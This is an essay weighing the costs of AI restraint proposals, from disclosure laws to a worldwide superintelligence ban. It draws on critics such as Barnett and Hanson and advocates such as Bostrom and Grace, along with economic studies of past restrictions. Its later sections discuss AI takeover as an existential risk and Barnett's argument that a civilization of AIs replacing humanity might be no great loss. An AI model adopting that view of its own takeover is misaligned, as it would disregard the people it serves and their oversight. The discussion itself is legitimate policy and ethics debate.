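# Do AI Safety Advocates Count the Costs of Their Own Proposals?

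## The complaint and the proposals it is aimed at

AI safety advocates are the researchers, campaigners and officials who recommend measures mainly to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. Some want laws that make developers publish their test results. Others want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such measures cost money, and any that slow AI development also delay any benefits it would bring. Critics complain that advocates seldom admit these drawbacks, almost never put numbers on them, and give them too little weight.

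In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, resigned and accused both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry, including his own company, to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He called this "pacing". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026).

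Opponents asked what the slowdown would sacrifice. President Trump pointed to the American lead over China, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson also criticized the idea and spoke of fearmongering. In November, Thayer (2026), in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, weighed the slowdown against medical progress and called for AI work to shift from self-improvement to curing cancer.

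### Who counts as an advocate

The complaint concerns people who recommend restraint, which here means any measure that slows, limits or stops AI development, from mandatory testing to a worldwide ban. Someone who is only worried about AI is not an advocate in this sense. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half of them put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher. The survey also found that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but that is not a call for restraint, because it would not hold back anyone's work.

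They disagree sharply about how much restraint is needed. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. Advocates have also criticised Anthropic for a draft federal bill that it circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than one already before Congress.

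Advocates differ even on whether to dwell on the benefits. Amodei opens both of his essays with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the most frustrating thing about Amodei's writing, because he thinks Amodei asserts the happy outcome more than he argues for it. The charge that "the community" ignores costs therefore covers people with opposite habits, so checking it requires specifying the advocate and the proposal.

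Motive also matters, because the definition above requires an advocate to act mainly to prevent catastrophe. The EconoTimes article, a repost from The Conversation, suggests that a slowdown might suit the leading companies, because expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could shut out smaller competitors, and a voluntary slowdown could put off stricter law. Alexander answers that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, and that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the idea that the fear is a corporate invention, but it does not settle whether a particular rule would also favour the firms that ask for it.

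### From disclosure laws to a worldwide ban

The proposals range from cheap to costly, but ranking them is inexact because a rule that costs one company little may make another lose its main market.

The least demanding proposals are disclosure and testing laws, which some states already have. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in 2025 ("frontier" means the most advanced models of the day), and New York has a similar law. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both states already require developers to test their models, publish a summary of the results and explain how they evaluate catastrophic risks. A year after passage, much in California depends on how the state implements the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects its choices to affect AI governance well beyond California.

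Outside audits are more demanding, because the developer has to open its work to strangers. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The deadlines are official but the accord remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House also did not intend a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized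 its terms to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Congress has not made any of this mandatory. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that, as of mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. By 4 December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, none of them law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it run a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

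The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its first version, from July, was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards. It would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill. The new text sets no binding federal safety standards, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July version, has not formally signed on.

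Licensing requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model, whereas a power to block lets the developer release it unless the government intervenes. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues regard as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. One drawback of licensing is the delay, even for a model that turns out to be harmless.

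Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to attempt this directly. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require set levels of human oversight. With these powers, the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

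Companies have meanwhile begun to pace themselves a little. Anthropic has started work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, and EconoTimes reported in September that OpenAI had agreed to do the same. News came on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). In a passage that StanislavKrym reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei considers the delay very substantial, given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that it holds back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Amodei also wants the law to make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before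 using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait.

Chip controls target hardware because advanced AI needs scarce chips and very large data centres, which governments can watch and count far more easily than they can software. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips to China, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so while it seeks Chinese cooperation on safety. But the restrictions can be hard to enforce. In the first week of December, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through another company. Huang claimed not to have known of it.

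A pause halts the development of the most advanced AI, either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. An open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, but Amodei thinks models were too weak then for anyone to learn much from one. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would temporarily pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. It has not become law. The AI Futures Project wants a conditional pause, in which nobody builds existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to do so safely.

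The strictest proposal is an indefinite worldwide ban. The campaign group ControlAI argues for measures at this end of the range. Amadori, who works there, holds that humanity's survival depends on restricting the development of powerful AI globally, and that rules on its deployment alone are not enough. No country could impose such a ban alone, so it would need cooperation between governments that distrust each other and a way to detect violations.

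### Three claims inside the complaint

The complaint bundles together three claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

One version of the complaint is that advocates do not acknowledge the costs. Reading each advocate's work settles whether this is true of them. It is not true of Amodei, whose September essay says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits".

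Another complaint is that advocates do not quantify the costs. Answering it requires a figure with a unit, such as deaths per year of delay, a percentage of national income, or dollars per audited model. The statement that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade gives a timeframe but no number of deaths, so it answers the complaint that advocates don't mention the costs, but not this one.

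The last claim is that advocates give the costs too little weight. This is the hardest to test because it depends on the size of the cost, how much risk the measure removes, and whose interests count. An advocate might publish a careful estimate of the deaths and then dismiss it. An advocate who never mentions costs might still be right if the measure is a disclosure law that takes a few people a few weeks to obey.

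### What the costs are

Six kinds of cost recur in the dispute.

- Deaths during delay: people die of diseases that a faster AI would have helped to cure in time.
- Lost income: growth in output and wages arrives later, or never.
- Compliance: developers spend money and staff time on tests, reports and auditors.
- Surveillance and concentrated power: enforcers must watch chips, data centres and researchers, and whoever hands out permissions gains power over everyone else.
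- Lost ground to rivals: a less careful company or country takes the lead.
- Backfire: restraint raises the danger, for example through a compute overhang, the unused computing power that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends.

The drawbacks differ by proposal. A disclosure law mostly imposes compliance costs. Deaths that useful AI could have prevented become a serious concern only when a measure delays that AI, and a worldwide ban would require the most surveillance.

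### Four ideas the argument depends on

Opportunity cost is the benefit that people give up when they choose one course over another. It is easy to overlook because nobody is billed for it. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic recently moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work. Their salaries may be the same as before, but the move still has an opportunity cost, which is whatever they would otherwise have built.

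Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. An AI system that permanently took every important decision away from people would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. A war that killed a billion people would not be one if the survivors could rebuild. Smith quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

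The phrase "permanently loses most of its potential" can also be used to argue against restraint. If humanity needs superintelligence to reach most of its potential, never building it would be a permanent loss too. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) makes roughly this case, arguing that a pause now would probably end the investment boom that drives AI forward, that progress would be difficult to restart, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. This loss occurs only if superintelligence is never built, so a pause that ends after two years does not cause it.

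Two ethical views differ on whom to count. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point. About eight billion people are alive, so on the person-affecting view the delay saves an expected 80 million lives, which must be weighed against the people who die during the year and whom an earlier superintelligence would have saved. On the impersonal view, the expected benefit also includes 1% of everyone who would be born in later centuries if humanity survived. If future generations are large enough, this benefit outweighs the year's deaths many times over.

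## The critics' case: the costs are ignored

Matthew Barnett has made the complaint bluntly. He worked at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, before co-founding Mechanize, a startup that wants to speed up the automation of work. In February 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom posted a model of the best time to launch superintelligence on LessWrong, a site where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. Barnett commented that readers would dislike it because it "violates a major taboo in the community". He described this as a taboo against pointing out that a pause would delay medical progress and so gravely harm billions of people alive now, including LessWrong's readers and their parents.

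In 2025 Barnett had made a similar charge against effective altruists, whose movement uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Many AI safety advocates come from the movement, and he still counted himself a member. He wrote that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than its other principles did, even though the case for it rests on factual assumptions he finds questionable.

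### Is there a taboo?

Barnett makes separate claims about how the community behaves and about the costs of a pause, and either could be true without the other. In his February comment, his only support for the claim about behaviour was a prediction of how readers would react. In 2025 he could cite an incident in which a well-known campaigner for a pause had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding Mechanize.

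Other effective altruists disagreed about what the insult showed. Some thought it was about money, because they believed Barnett had worked on grants from people worried about AI and was now using what he had learned to speed up AI. Barnett denied misusing any grant and said the startup had no financial connection with his earlier funders. Several people called the attack unreasonable and the campaigner unrepresentative, while one thought the campaigner had said what a lot of people were feeling. Barnett's comment had a score of minus one at one point, and a reader it had not persuaded asked others to stop voting it down because it deserved a hearing.

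This is weak evidence for a taboo on mentioning the deaths. One defender pointed out that Barnett had been arguing publicly and at length against a slowdown for at least two and a half years. He was insulted only when he started a company, which looks more like anger at a perceived defection than enforcement of a taboo.

The evidence from LessWrong is mixed. The site carried Bostrom's paper, and several people who replied to Barnett there addressed the substance of his argument. One asked how likely ordinary medicine was to extend lives without superintelligence. The same reader thought Barnett had caricatured the forum, since many of its members are very afraid for their own families and not only for distant generations. In late November, wolajacy posted an open case against a pause there.

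The most useful evidence comes from a safety advocate, Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers and wants to stop dangerous AI soon. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating", which is the attitude Barnett complains of. But she presents this as a disagreement with her own circle, where she writes that the "sophisticated and worldly position" is to be very concerned about over-regulation. Some of the people she meets worry that if AI development stopped, it would not restart for an extremely long time. She would not find so many people to disagree with if her community had a strict taboo on discussing the costs of restraint.

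Grace's post had 398 points and wolajacy's had 10, but Grace is far better known and her post had been up for weeks longer, so the gap is weak evidence.

Amodei's September essay also weakens the charge. He writes in the first paragraph that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. This opening acknowledges the value of faster medicine, but it doesn't include the figure Barnett asks for, the number of people who would die while companies pace themselves. "Taboo" seems too strong a word. The evidence better fits the milder charge that many advocates mention the cost but give it little weight.

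### Does a delay harm people or only fail to help them?

Barnett claims that AI would speed up medicine and that a pause would therefore cause deaths. In his comments he relies on Bostrom's model for this and adds no estimate of his own. At one point he speaks of regulation causing "billions of deaths". About 60 million people die each year, so a delay would have to last more than thirty years to cause that many deaths, even if superintelligence would have prevented every one. On the same generous assumption, a pause of a year or two could still cause tens of millions of deaths. Barnett also concedes that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk from AI being low.

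One reader accepted that slowing research might lead to deaths but objected to calling this "harm". If a scientist retires a year before finding a cure, patients die who might have lived, but nobody thinks the scientist harmed them, and their families can't sue, because the disease killed them. On this view, a regulator who slows research has failed to prevent some deaths, which is bad, but people generally demand a stronger justification for harming someone than for failing to help.

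Barnett answered that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head has harmed the patient. In his view, a law that forcibly stops companies from developing cures is more like the gunman than the retiring scientist, and whether anyone can sue is irrelevant.

Under his distinction, Anthropic's decision to delay its own training run by six weeks would count as declining to contribute, while a law imposing the same delay on every company would count as harm, although the same patients might die. The choice of word affects who has to justify what, but it doesn't change the number of deaths, and anyone assessing a pause has to count them either way.

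### Hanson's argument from history

While Barnett argues from cures that nobody has invented yet, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues from the record of earlier technologies. In a 2026 blog post, he observed that the last few centuries brought many huge changes, and that people could have called most of them unprecedented in some respect. He wrote that those who fear the latest change, whom he calls "doomers", generally welcomed some of the earlier ones. He added that they have often blocked a change in some large region for a time, and that this has "on average gone quite badly for those regions".

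Hanson admits that each change probably carried some risk of huge losses. He wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad compared with past changes, and the usual ones don't persuade him. He does not accept that AIs are an alien species, that they will merge into a single agent or that their effects are impossible to forecast. He thinks of them as humanity's descendants, because they take on human values from the human writing that developers train them on. They might kill humans, but he doesn't expect it. He grants that AI may also be faster and more disruptive than past technologies, but most of those had novel features too. He would use insurance to address job losses and is willing to use legal liability to "modestly deter" the worse scenarios, so he does not oppose everything that advocates ask for.

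The weak point is the phrase "on average", since Hanson offers no list of blocked changes with their results. When a reader asked for examples, the discussion turned to nuclear power. Another reader objected that it is hard to call the technology blocked indefinitely when the United States has 94 working reactors and France has 57. The reply was that nuclear power's potential was vastly larger. Another commenter argued that such a list would miss successful restrictions, because if opponents of truly bad ideas usually win, those ideas never go ahead and nobody later counts blocking them as a success.

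### What earlier restrictions cost

Economists have carefully measured the cost of some restrictions, and those on nuclear power are among the best studied. In the few years after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed roughly half of its nuclear capacity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records of German power plants to train a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Comparing the prediction with what happened, they found that coal plants and imported electricity had filled most of the gap. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of their paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year. They concluded that the benefits of closing the reactors could exceed this cost only if policymakers greatly overestimated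 the risk or the cost of a nuclear accident.

Japan idled its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared price rises, temperatures and deaths in 21 large cities. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014, which they judged to be more than the accident itself had caused.

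Both results support Hanson's argument. But nuclear power was a working technology with a known output, and researchers could see what replaced it. A pause on superintelligence would delay benefits that nobody has yet observed, so new drugs are the closer comparison.

In 1962 the United States began to require companies to prove that a drug works before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman predicted from earlier years how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He found that the number reaching the market had fallen by more than half, and he blamed the law for the whole drop. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas later compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something besides the American law was making drugs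 harder to find, and Peltzman, who looked only at the United States, had counted its effect as a cost of regulation.

A later reform, by contrast, sped up drug approval. From 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged drug companies fees and used the money to hire more reviewers, who had to meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated how much sooner drugs arrived as a result and what the earlier sales were worth to patients and producers. They put the gain at the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the harm was 56,000 years of life lost, based on drugs that were submitted under the faster system and later withdrawn as unsafe. By these estimates, the earlier delays had done more harm than good. However, the reform shortened the wait for a reviewer and kept the requirement to test. It is therefore as relevant to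 how many staff an AI licensing scheme should have as to whether AI should be licensed.

The best-known restriction that prevented harm also came from the FDA. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for nausea. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better safety data and did not approve it. The drug injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The official count for the United States, where women had received it only as samples or in trials, was 17.

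The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better match for a global pause, because almost every country joined it. The treaty phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated the worldwide cost at $235 billion up to 2060. It estimated the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, not counting about 330,000 fewer deaths from skin cancer. These figures are projections, since no one can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

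Hanson's examples are good, but they do not establish his claim about the average restriction. When the successful restrictions were adopted, scientists could already point to damage or to missing safety data, and industry had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals within reach. Advocates and critics disagree mainly about whether AI is like these cases.

### Why a worldwide pause is different

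A reader of Hanson's post made the most important objection. Hanson's evidence comes from regions that blocked a technology while others went ahead with it, so people could see what the blocking regions were missing. Economists assessed American drug law in this way, by comparing the United States with Britain. During a worldwide pause, no country would be going ahead, so nobody could observe what was being lost.

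A region that blocks a technology can usually limit the damage. Germany imported electricity after closing its nuclear plants, and a country that bans a drug can lift the ban if patients recover abroad. A global AI pause would remove these remedies, so it could do more harm than a regional ban. The harm could also be harder to see, because people would go on dying at the usual rate, which would look normal.

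The other part of the reply is that extinction allows no recovery, whereas a country that makes a mistake about nuclear power can build reactors later. Hanson's record is also weaker evidence about this kind of risk than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has survived a hundred changes as large as he has in mind. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the risk per change, at 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of trials, or 3% here. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths. The true limit is higher still, because nobody would be left to keep the record if one of those changes had killed everyone.

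Hanson answers that the same reasoning would have justified blocking all hundred changes. The fact that history can't rule out a risk doesn't show that the risk exists, so advocates need evidence about AI in particular to treat it differently. The reader who raised the objection then asked Hanson what evidence, gathered before anyone deploys such a system, could outweigh the regional record. That is a fair question for both sides, since a position is untestable if a critic would accept nothing short of a catastrophe as evidence, or if an advocate would never accept that a system is safe enough.

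### Why advocates might overlook the costs

If advocates do give the costs too little weight, critics have several explanations, none of which requires anyone to be dishonest.

One possible explanation is selection. People join a campaign against AI risk because they already think the risk is high. Someone who later decides that delay does more harm than good has reasons to leave, as the reaction to Barnett suggests, and those who remain agree with each other a little more. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have studied who leaves and why, and Grace's arguments with her own circle suggest that the sorting is far from complete. Selection also affects the critics, several of whom build or sell AI.

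Another explanation is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority. Barnett argues that if possible future people each carry significant weight, and there might be more than 10²³ of them, then everyone alive today counts for almost nothing by comparison. He calls this a "ghastly moral stance" and would reject it even if he thought AI more dangerous than he does. Thompson (2026) similarly argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that a philosophy which grants equal weight to all beings who may ever exist favours safety so heavily that "innovation is impossible and freedom is intolerable".

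This would explain neglect of the costs among people who hold longtermist views and decide by them. But a person can favour restraint while counting only people alive today, since extinction would kill them too. Several of those who replied to Barnett made this argument, and added that fast AI development could hurt people now through mass unemployment or concentrated power. If an advocate's recommendation still holds when future generations are left out, it doesn't depend on longtermism.

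The third possible explanation is psychological. Nobody can identify the people who would die because a cure came late. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave volunteers five dollars and a chance to donate some of it to hungry children in Africa. Those who read about one named girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions gave $1.14. Drug regulators face a similar problem, because the victims of a dangerous medicine they approved appear on television, while people who die waiting for a good one seldom learn that it was coming.

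This explanation is convincing for a disclosure law or a drug rule. It is less convincing for extinction, because the victims of a future AI catastrophe are just as anonymous as the patients waiting for treatment. If anything, the patients are easier to picture, as in the case of Amodei's father. An advocate who worries about unnamed victims of AI but ignores unnamed patients must have some other reason for treating them differently, perhaps that a catastrophe makes a more vivid story than a year of slow medical progress.

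Thompson suggests another cause, that the movement has the psychology of a religion and treats anyone who questions its premise as a heretic. This claim resembles Barnett's about a "sacred" value and needs the same kind of evidence. Barnett later conceded that his own comparison with a cult had probably angered people more than it informed them.

### The opinion pieces against pacing

Amodei's September essay drew hostile commentary, much of it more concerned with his motives or forecasts than with lives lost to delay. Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, believes the concern for safety is sincere. But he argues that models have improved so fast that other things have fallen behind, and that slower progress would benefit companies such as Anthropic commercially by giving them time to close these gaps. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business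 models than AI models*, likewise suggests that a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson's own income comes from subscribers, so he has less at stake than most of the critics, though he says he has become a keen user of AI coding tools.

Ben Goertzel, a veteran researcher on artificial general intelligence, reacted within days. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, calls the appeal for pacing "dubious" and the thesis that superintelligence would kill everyone "extremely incorrect". He leads SingularityNET, which is developing its own AI.

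Jensen Huang of Nvidia went furthest. In a September interview with CBS News, he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero and urged the industry to move at full speed. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that only weeks earlier Huang had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. If the risk were zero, delay would have no safety benefit to weigh against its losses. Huang therefore avoids the comparison by putting the risk at zero, and his estimate doesn't cover anything that might happen after 2030.

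Huang's evidence is a list of failed predictions, which 龙 reported in *黄仁勋发声*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Forecasters said that AI would replace radiologists within five years, but hospitals now need more of them than ever. People thought the early language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Huang also said that a forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six to twelve months was wrong, but Anthropic has since reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Even a longer list would prove little unless someone also counted the predictions that were too cautious. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, and according to the same article it is working with banks and investors to finance new data centres.

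On 28 September *TIME* ran another opinion piece, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, by Kumar (2026). Ravi Kumar S is chief executive of Cognizant, which helps large companies install and use AI. A month later he told investors that the changes AI is bringing were a "multibillion-dollar opportunity" and that the firm had over 8,500 AI projects with clients, as Gandharv (2026) reported in *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*. In 2025 he had already said he expected AI to open up a bigger market than Cognizant had ever had, according to Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025) in *Cognizant’s CEO on staying ahead of the tech jobs ‘tsunami’*. His financial interest is less direct than Huang's, because Cognizant earns its money by helping clients use existing models, and they could keep buying that help for years even if the next model arrived late.

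## The advocates' case: the costs are known and smaller than the risk

The best-known argument for putting safety ahead of speed starts by adding up the costs of delay. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could have lived on the energy of stars that now burn unused. By that estimate, every second of delay looks ruinous. He still concluded that safety should come first, and Barnett describes that reasoning as the first step in the standard case for slowing AI. Some advocates call the costs of restraint trivial on similar grounds. Others weigh the costs and ask for less restraint as a result, and some object to how critics set up the comparison.

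### The astronomical waste argument

Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each life lasts a century, settling the supercluster one second later means that more than ten trillion people never live. He considers this estimate cautious because it assumes that people keep their biological bodies. One star might instead power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and he thinks a human brain needs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Computers that simulated human minds could then support 10³⁸ people at a time across the supercluster, and each second of delay would prevent about 10²⁹ lives.

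So far this is an argument for moving quickly. If the lives would be good, and count equally no matter when people live them, then colonizing space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity.

Bostrom then compares starting late with never starting. He claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. The paper gives only this result, but we can reconstruct the arithmetic. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for one billion, each year of delay would lose one billionth of the future. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save, on average, one hundredth of the future, which is equivalent to ten million years. Bostrom therefore advises utilitarians to simply minimize existential risk.

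By the same arithmetic, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. The 60 million people who die in an ordinary year hardly affect the result. But a pause that raised the risk by the same amount, perhaps by handing the lead to a careless country, would be just as clearly wrong, and nobody can measure effects that small. The argument implies that advocates should ignore almost every cost except added risk, but it doesn't help them work out whether a particular pause would raise or lower the risk.

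The argument also depends on counting people who don't yet exist, as Bostrom acknowledges. He works through the person-affecting view too, under which extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. He puts that loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, which would make extinction "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

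He then adds a complication that favours speed. Some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit from the colonization of space, and could gain enormously long lives, if medicine learned to halt ageing in time. He thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. On the person-affecting view, it would then matter a great deal that advanced technology arrived before they died, so anyone who held this view would have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Advocates cite the paper to justify ignoring the cost of delay, but in it he also explained why people who hold the person-affecting view should count that cost, 23 years before Barnett complained of a taboo.

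### Would a civilization of AIs count as a loss?

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, accepts Bostrom's reasoning for asteroids. A large enough asteroid would kill everyone and might leave nothing that could ever colonize space, so deflecting it would protect the whole future. But AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably remain, and they might build their own civilization and spread through the galaxy. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but in his view the 10²³ future lives would still count toward the total, because other minds would live them.

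He had argued more sharply in 2025 that a utilitarian who cares about all sentient beings has no obvious reason to prefer a galaxy of humans to a galaxy of AIs, so the usual case for delay must rest on an unstated preference for the human species. He compared AI takeover to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone who runs the world dies and others replace them.

Readers of that earlier post objected that Barnett had assumed what he needed to prove. One said that valuing an AI civilization about as highly as a human one was a very strong claim, and that he couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling the alternative speciesism. Another expected AIs not to care about what humans care about. Barnett replied that an AI civilization might turn out better or worse than ours, and that the right response is to suspend judgment.

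His argument depends on that symmetry, because a small expected difference is enough to restore Bostrom's conclusion. If, for example, a civilization of AIs would be worth 99% as much as a human one, losing humanity would destroy only 1% of the future's value. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years.

One reason to expect a difference is that humans certainly have experiences, whereas nobody knows whether AIs do. Bostrom calls the possible result "a Disneyland without children", a rich and busy world with nobody to enjoy it. Barnett thinks this worry gives biological brains an unjustified special status. Even if he is right that a computer could be conscious, the particular systems that took over might not be. Another reason is that those systems would have killed or overpowered eight billion people, which is some evidence about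 how they treat other minds.

Barnett also argues that nobody can predict effects over such long periods. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years. Almost nobody would support a catastrophic war because someone had calculated that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years. He asks advocates to show that a delay would permanently improve the future, since it might only postpone the same handover to AI.

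One reader answered that some long-run predictions are easier than others. Someone who learned five million years ago that humans were coming could not have foreseen the details, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and chimpanzees would decline. This is a fair point about extinction, which is easier to foresee than the course of a housing market, but it is weaker support for a delay, because an advocate must also show that the extra time would change which kind of AI ends up in charge. The effects of a year of safety research could last as long as humanity does if it prevents a takeover, but if it only postpones one, Barnett is right and the benefit is a year.

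### Are people alive today a rounding error?

Barnett's moral objection is that anyone who counts 10²³ possible people must treat everyone now alive as negligible. This objection does not depend on what AIs are like. It is correct against strict utilitarianism, because eight billion is less than a ten-trillionth of 10²³, so the present generation makes almost no difference to the total.

But an advocate can care about future generations without adding up lives in this way. A parent can want to leave a habitable world to grandchildren without thinking that the interests of 10²³ strangers outweigh the family's. Bostrom allows that moral views combining utility with other principles might favour either speed or safety. In his 2026 essay, Barnett doesn't say that future people are worthless; he leaves them out mainly because he thinks nobody can predict how today's choices will affect them. He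 also accepts that delay would be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction enough. This puts him closer to the more cautious advocates than his language suggests.

Katja Grace thinks overregulation matters far less than underregulation, a view much like Bostrom's conclusion but without his arithmetic. She extends it to the worry about getting the details of regulation wrong. She expects that such mistakes will very often just slow AI down by accident, and she puts that in the same category as overregulation, where she thinks the stakes are tiny.

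Grace's claim is plausible if the alternative to overregulation is a substantial chance of extinction and if a stopped technology would eventually restart, as she expects. But "too much" regulation covers very different mistakes. A needless year of paperwork delays some medicine, while a badly designed world regulator might help one government dominate the others, which would be hard to reverse. Grace calls the comparison "an obvious pragmatic fact" but gives no figures for either side, so she doesn't show that the costs are small.

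### Carlsmith's case for a few years

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, discusses the costs more fully in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He writes that restraint "isn't costless" even if governments could run it perfectly, because it postpones any benefits that only potentially dangerous AI can bring.

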